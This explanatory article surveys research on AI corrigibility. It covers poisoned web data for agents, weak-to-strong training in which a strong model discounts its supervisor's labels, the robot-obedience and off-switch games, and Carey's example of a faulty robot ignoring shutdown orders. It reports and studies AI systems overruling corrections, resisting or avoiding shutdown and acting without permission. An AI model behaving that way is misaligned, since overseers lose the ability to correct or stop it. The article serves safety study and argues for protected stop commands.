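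Graf and colleagues also simulated how standard web-data filters would treat planted comments. Of the pages with planted comments that reached the filters, 5.5% passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters rejected both kinds of page mostly for reasons unrelated to poisoning, so their strictness gave little protection. Having a model rewrite the text removed crude poison such as gibberish, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived, because a good paraphrase preserves what a text says.

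Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poisoned documents, and consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. A harmful command may be easier to recognise than the documents that trained the model to produce it. Rejecting a safe command by mistake delays the user but doesn't remove knowledge from the model, as discarding a harmless document can.

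## A capable model that overrules its human supervisors

The judge models described earlier are separate from the model whose training labels they screen. A model in training can also screen the labels meant to correct it, by giving less weight to those that differ from its own predictions. If the model is more accurate than its supervisors, this keeps it from learning their mistakes. But if it has the fault they are trying to fix, it will discount their corrections as errors.

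### A strong model trained by a weak one

In 2023 researchers at OpenAI asked how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model in place of the people. They trained it on correct labels and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling for the student's performance. Their measure of success was

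performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is a model's accuracy on a test with correct answers. A student that only matches its supervisor scores zero, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 100%. In a small test on photographs, the supervisor was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%. The student therefore recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or 42%.

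The main tests used models related to GPT-4, the smallest about as capable as GPT-2 from 2019. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by margins that varied widely.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence term in the loss |
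| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than its supervisor |
| Preference labels for ChatGPT's reward models | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the responses, without the preferences, which added roughly 10–20 points |

Burns and colleagues suggest that students can beat their supervisors because they learned much of what a task needs before seeing any labels, so the labels only have to draw this knowledge out. Burns and colleagues don't explain why this worked so poorly for preference labels.

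### The confidence term

The confidence term encourages the student to keep its own answer when the supervisor disagrees. For a yes-or-no question, the loss is

(1 − α) CE(f, fw) + α CE(f, f̂).

Here f is the student's probability for "yes", fw is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's answer rounded to 0 or 1. CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when f equals the second quantity in the brackets. Minimizing the sum is the same as training the student towards a single target, (1 − α)fw + αf̂. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training and then stays there.

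Suppose the student gives "yes" a 90% chance and the supervisor gives it 20%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 20%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1, or 80%, so the student barely has to move. If the student had started at 60% and its answer still rounded to "yes", the target would again be 80%, and training on a label that contradicted the student would make it more confident. The confidence term can therefore reverse the pull of such a label, which the flip likelihood described earlier can only shrink towards zero.

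If a probability above 50% counts as "yes", a contrary label on an example can't flip the student's answer to it once α passes 0.5, about 13% of the way through training. After that, only labels on other examples can change that answer.

The rounding threshold varies so that half of each batch counts as "yes", because the datasets had equal numbers of each answer. If a student favoured "yes" on 70 of 100 questions, the 20 least confident of those answers would count as "no". A developer who didn't know the true balance of answers could introduce errors this way.

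With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence term raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made small students slightly worse. Large students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, and in a few cases a student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the labels it had trained on.

Burns and colleagues could tell that these disagreements were improvements because they had the correct answers. They checked those answers many times while developing their methods, although they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end. A developer whose model surpassed every available expert would see only that the model disagreed with the experts' labels. Correct answers also help developers decide when to stop training. On the language questions, stopping when the student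 was most accurate recovered 10 points more of the gap than stopping when it best matched the supervisor's labels.

The results also depend on the kind of mistake the supervisor makes. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, students easily outperformed their labels. Errors that followed a simple pattern were much harder to overcome. In an extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's opinion to every question ("I think this is correct. What do you think?"), so the student could easily copy it. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term.

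That test may resemble human supervision more closely than the main experiments do. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they may be good at predicting what a person would say, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues give this as one of two main reasons their results could be too optimistic. The other is that their models had probably read human answers to similar questions before the experiments, which would be impossible for questions no human can answer.

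### Weak supervision since 2023

Burns and colleagues also tried a simple filter that kept only the 5–20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. It helped when about 60% of the labels were correct but stopped helping at 70–80%. Later methods choose labels more carefully. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects reliable subsets of noisy labels to train reward models that judge steps of reasoning in biology. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each of its labels is correct. On general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained on the labels that passed this filter did as well as students trained on correct labels, and sometimes better. Repeating the procedure, with each student supervising the next, brought further gains.

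This filter avoids the main danger of the confidence term because it relies on signs that the supervisor was unsure or confused, not on whether the student agrees. But nobody can read a human annotator's activations, so a developer would have to use other evidence, such as the repeated questions discussed earlier.

Theorists have also worked out when a student can outperform its supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites several proofs from 2025, including one by Medvedev and colleagues for very simple networks and one by Mulgund and Pabbaraju that relates the student's gain to how badly it fits the supervisor's labels. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives this result for a student that has already learned about the tasks in earlier training. That assumption fails when people correct a model because it has missed something, and the model's resistance to bad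 labels then also preserves its error.

### When a robot does better by disobeying

An older line of research treats the question as one of obedience. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a person who gives a robot an order at each step. The robot is trying to do what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is. The value of an action is

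reward = θ · φ,

where φ is a list of the action's features, such as its speed and cost, and θ is the weight that the person gives to each. The person makes mistakes, but seldom expensive ones. In the simplified version that Milli and colleagues mostly study, where one step doesn't affect the next, the probability of an order is proportional to exp(reward / β). A β near zero describes a person who always gives the best order, and a very large β describes one who gives orders at random.

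The robot treats each order as a noisy observation of θ, much as a forecaster treats a thermometer reading. Milli and colleagues define its obedience as the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the average extra reward from its own choice:

Δ = E[reward of the robot's action − reward of the ordered action].

They prove that a robot never has a negative advantage if its model is correct and it acts on its average estimate of θ given all the orders so far. Such a robot is completely obedient only if the person never makes a mistake.

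In an invented example, a warehouse robot can take a short route or a long one, and the short one is worth 2 points more to its supervisor. With β = 2, the supervisor orders the short route 73% of the time. A robot that always obeys loses an average of 0.54 points per trip, while one that has learned from many orders that the short route is better takes it every time and loses nothing.

Now suppose that on one trip in ten the short route is wet, which makes the long route worth 20 points more. The supervisor almost always orders the long route on those trips, but the robot's model has no feature for wet floors. About two thirds of all orders are still for the short route, so the robot keeps taking the short route. It gains an average of 0.48 points per trip by ignoring mistaken orders but loses 2 by ignoring correct ones. About seven in ten of the orders it overrules are mistakes, yet it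 would do better to obey every order. A screening method can be right about most of what it rejects and still do harm if the correct items it rejects matter more than the mistaken ones.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten actions, ten random features and β = 2. With the right features, the robot's advantage rose to the maximum possible, while its obedience fell until it followed only the best orders. The robot could eventually gain more with a less reliable supervisor, but it took longer to learn from the noisier orders. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it needed to be but still reached the full advantage. When features were missing, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could become negative.

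The effect of a wrong β also depends on how the robot estimates θ. The simulated robots used no prior and chose the weights that made the orders they had seen most probable. A wrong β then scales all the weights by the same factor, which leaves the best action unchanged. The theoretically optimal robot combines the orders with a prior, so a wrong β can change what it does. Forecasters have the same problem in setting σo and σb.

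### A test for missing features

Milli and colleagues propose a way for the robot to detect that its model is wrong. The robot first obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation. It then takes each order separately, finds the weights that best explain it, and checks whether the ordered action is the best one under those weights. Unless nearly all the orders pass this check, the robot obeys from then on.

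For example, suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action better than both others. If the person orders it anyway, something outside the model may matter to them. In the simulations, this test helped robots whose models lacked features and did not hurt robots with complete models.

The test would miss the wet floor. When there are only two options and their features differ, some set of weights can explain whichever one is chosen, so the robot always passes. A preference label is this kind of choice. Even with ten actions, a model with nine features can almost always explain any order.

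*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a different failure. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a theory of machines that learn a person's goals by interacting with that person. Suppose a programming error makes a robot record a good action and a bad one as the same action. While the person keeps ordering the good action, the robot predicts every order perfectly and passes the test. Once it passes, it chooses for itself and takes the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot could permanently ignore that order.

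Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but that for now designers should make sure the robots err on the side of obedience.

### The off-switch game

Three of the same researchers had already asked when a robot would let a person switch it off. In Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot has three options. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. The action is worth U to the person, and being switched off is worth zero. The robot's incentive to wait is

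Δ = E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0),

where π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U.

If the person always decides correctly, Δ is never negative, because the person will stop the robot only when the action would do harm, and the robot's goal is also to avoid harm. If the person sometimes decides wrongly, the result depends on how confident the robot is. In the next table, an action is worth 4 points if it is good and −6 if it is bad.

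| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting, if the person errs 10% of the time | Error rate above which the robot won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 2.3 | 39% |
| 90% | 3.0 | 3.2 | 14% |
| 98% | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3% |

A robot that is 98% sure will bypass anyone who makes more than about three mistakes in a hundred. If it is overconfident, as many judge models are, it will bypass people whose decisions it needs.

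Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ measures how steeply the person's willingness to allow an action rises with its value, and P(C) is the probability that the person overrides the robot's best guess. Waiting becomes more attractive as uncertainty grows and as the person's decisions depend more closely on the action's value.

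The researchers don't think a robot should always wait for a person's decision. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. A designer also can't simply make the robot very uncertain, since it would then be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot that asks too often and one that resists an unreliable person.

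The argument for waiting also assumes that the robot can learn what U is only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot has another source, it may prefer to disable the switch, find out U for itself and then decide.

Private information weakens the argument further. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits.

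| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely. If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1 should refuse, because running the code would average −1, and a user with version 2 should agree, which makes the overall average payoff 1. If the assistant runs the version 1 code without asking and asks only about the version 2 code, the average rises to 1.75. The best policy therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the user more information can make the best policy ask less often, so better-informed supervisors don't guarantee a more deferential system.

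### A sign error in the robot's goals

Carey mainly objects that these arguments assume the robot's model of human values is basically right. In one example, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe one is worth 1. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person orders.

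The loss of 50 occurs when the robot is faulty and θ is 1, which is 5% of cases. The person loses 2.5 points on average from these cases, more than they can gain in the others. An off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help. The robot learns something about θ from the order to stop, but the faulty robot prefers the risky action for both values of θ.

If the designers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe action and earns 1 point, and a faulty one shuts down and earns nothing, so the average is 0.9. This fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the person could press the switch, because the faulty robot then does so and the average is negative again.

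Carey also considers rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. A large reward makes even a working robot shut itself down. A reward equal to what the robot would otherwise have received can work, but only if avoiding the switch leaves the robot slightly worse off. The robot will avoid the switch for even a tiny benefit.

Later work states the conditions for safe deference more precisely, and they are hard to meet. In *Human Control* (2023), Carey and Everitt prove that a robot of this kind shuts down when it should if, among other things, the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and the robot knows everything the person has observed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the original result requires a robot that is already trying to serve the person's interests, and building one is an unsolved problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the same weak points: an irrational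 person, an overconfident robot, other sources of information and a wrong model.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as one over whether a robot's freedom to disobey is a feature or a bug. Milli and colleagues are right that a system that obeys every order can't outperform the person giving the orders, and the language models trained by Burns and colleagues did outperform their supervisors. But Carey is also right that a shutdown order matters most when the system's model is wrong, which is also when the system is most likely to consider the order a mistake. The system can't settle whether the order is a mistake by checking its own model, because a fault in the model can also affect the check.

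### Stop commands that skip the check

A compromise is to let a model discount ordinary feedback but exempt stop commands and authorised corrections from any plausibility test. Carey proposes something similar for shutdown, in which a small, simple piece of code watches for the command and overrides everything else. Its designers could verify it thoroughly, and it would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove or avoid it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise treats obeying commands and preserving access to the switch as two separate requirements.

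The argument for the exemption is that wrongly ignoring a shutdown command can do much more harm than wrongly obeying one. In Carey's example, an unnecessary shutdown loses 1 point and a necessary one saves 50, so obeying is worthwhile if the command has more than about a 2% chance of being right. A well-calibrated system that knew these payoffs would obey without an exemption. The exemption is for a system that puts the chance at 0.1% when it is 30%, or that mistakes a loss for a gain or vice versa.

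Under such a rule, the system would check who sent a command, not whether the command seems sensible. It would ignore the toddler, who wouldn't be authorised. Weather centres' blocklists similarly exclude a station regardless of what it reports.

Exempting corrections from screening is riskier than exempting stop commands. Someone with a stolen password could interrupt a service by stopping the model, but could do more lasting damage by retraining it. A developer could require two people to approve each correction and show them the model's objections first. The model's disagreement would then prompt a review, as the flags on the low ozone readings eventually did, without reducing the correction's weight.

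The exemption would also have to apply during training. If a developer used Burns and colleagues' confidence term on every example, the term could reinforce errors the model was confident about. Setting the term's weight, α, to zero for authorised corrections would prevent this, though a few corrections might still have little effect among thousands of other examples.

Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that switched itself off in the fast lane would be more dangerous than one that first pulled over. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right behaviour depends on the circumstances, and asks for systems that don't try to prevent shutdown requests in specified situations. It doesn't object to a system that encourages people to shut it down when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Designers would therefore have to define a safe stop for each setting in advance, so that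 the system doesn't have to judge this when told to stop.

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models, for public consultation. The code aims to keep people in meaningful control as developers work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Exempting stop commands and authorised corrections from screening would be one way to pursue that aim. Microsoft intends the code to guide development from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well models follow it.

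Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, called the company's code of conduct a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). A model could learn such a code imperfectly in training. *The Veto Variable* considers it plausible that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown would produce a model that stays correctable. Carey's separate piece of software doesn't depend on that training succeeding. A developer can use both methods by training the model to accept a stop command and keeping a control outside the model that cuts off its access to computers and tools.
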